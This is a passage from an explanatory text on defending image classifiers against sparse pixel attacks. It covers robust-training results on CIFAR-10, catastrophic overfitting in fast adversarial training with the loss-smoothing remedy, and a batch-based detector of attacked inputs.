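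To adapt the attack for training, they randomly chose one of its two versions for each batch of images. They also let it work on one choice of pixels for longer before starting again, because it had few steps. Finally, they trained with a budget of 120 changed pixels for a test budget of 20.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, using Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the 2026 attack from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The last column counts an image as broken if either GRS or the older ensemble succeeds. (The ordinary model's figure comes from the ensemble alone.)

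| Training | Accuracy without attack | 20 pixels, GRS | 20 pixels, GRS or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | – | 0.0% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

sTRADES is better than sAT in every column and gives up only 4.1 points of ordinary accuracy. However, these robust accuracies are upper bounds, and a better attack could lower them further.

With 180 models, Hammoudeh and Lowd's run-off method certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any 24 changed pixels. This is higher than sAT's 31.9% accuracy under attacks that change 20 pixels, even though the certificate allows more changes. sTRADES may still be more robust than the certified method, but no one has proved it. sTRADES is certainly more accurate without an attack, since partition voting is only 62.4% accurate with 115 models and probably less with 180.

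### Why faster training collapses

Running 20 attack steps for every training step is slow. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that using only one attack step reduced robust accuracy against the ensemble from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. The model learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting.

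In dense training, this happens because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size, so a smaller version of the same change may still fool the model. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same was true of sparse attacks by scaling the one-step changes between zero and full strength. One model was right on 77.5% of unaltered images. Its accuracy was at least 69.1% at every strength they tested, and 90.4% at full strength. Yet the ensemble fooled it on every image by changing different pixels. The one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels, so existing remedies that adjust the size of the changes didn't solve the problem.

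Training against more changed pixels improved the choice but made training unstable. When training allowed up to 120 changed pixels, one model classified only 32.5% of unaltered images correctly.

Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the loss. Training works best when a small change to the model's parameters changes the gradient only slightly. In adversarial training, the gradient also depends on the worst perturbation for the current parameters. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the parameters, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for each. The bound on the change in the gradient is:

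change in gradient ≤ A × (distance from θ₁ to θ₂) + B × (distance from δ₁ to δ₂) + C

A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. As the two settings get closer, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second may not, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly.

A tiny update to the model might make a completely different set of 20 pixels the best ones to attack, so the best sparse perturbation can move especially far. On CIFAR-10, two such perturbations can be 11 apart in L2 distance, compared with at most about 3.5 under an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 1 under an L2 limit of 0.5.

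The remedy, Fast-LS-l0, smooths the loss in two ways. It uses soft labels, such as 90% "cat" instead of 100%, which limit how sharply the loss can change when any one score changes. It also uses a trade-off loss like the one in sTRADES, part of which depends only on the unaltered image and so doesn't change abruptly when the worst perturbation does. Zhong and colleagues report that the combination prevents catastrophic overfitting and greatly narrows the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

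### Detecting an attack

A defender can also try to detect altered inputs instead of classifying them correctly. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows and can change. For example, the 2026 residual rule for power grids misses false readings that preserve the meters' normal errors.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of recent images together by comparing it with a set of genuine images. It measures how widely the features that the classifier computes just before its final answer are spread, and how they respond to a little random noise. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly pools the two sets and splits them at random, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. This keeps the false alarm rate at a chosen level if the genuine inputs haven't changed in character.

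The detector caught almost every batch of ten attacked images at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and outperformed earlier methods when only some images in a batch were altered. It also remained effective against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the perturbation to avoid this detector.

These results cover attacks limited by measures such as L∞ and L2 and may not carry over to sparse attacks. The noise test relies on an altered image lying just across a class boundary, which need not be true when an attacker replaces 20 pixels with extreme colours. Batch testing also helps the defender more against some attackers than others. A query-only attacker who submits thousands of altered images could fill a batch, while someone with a copy of the model can prepare the attack in private and submit a single image.
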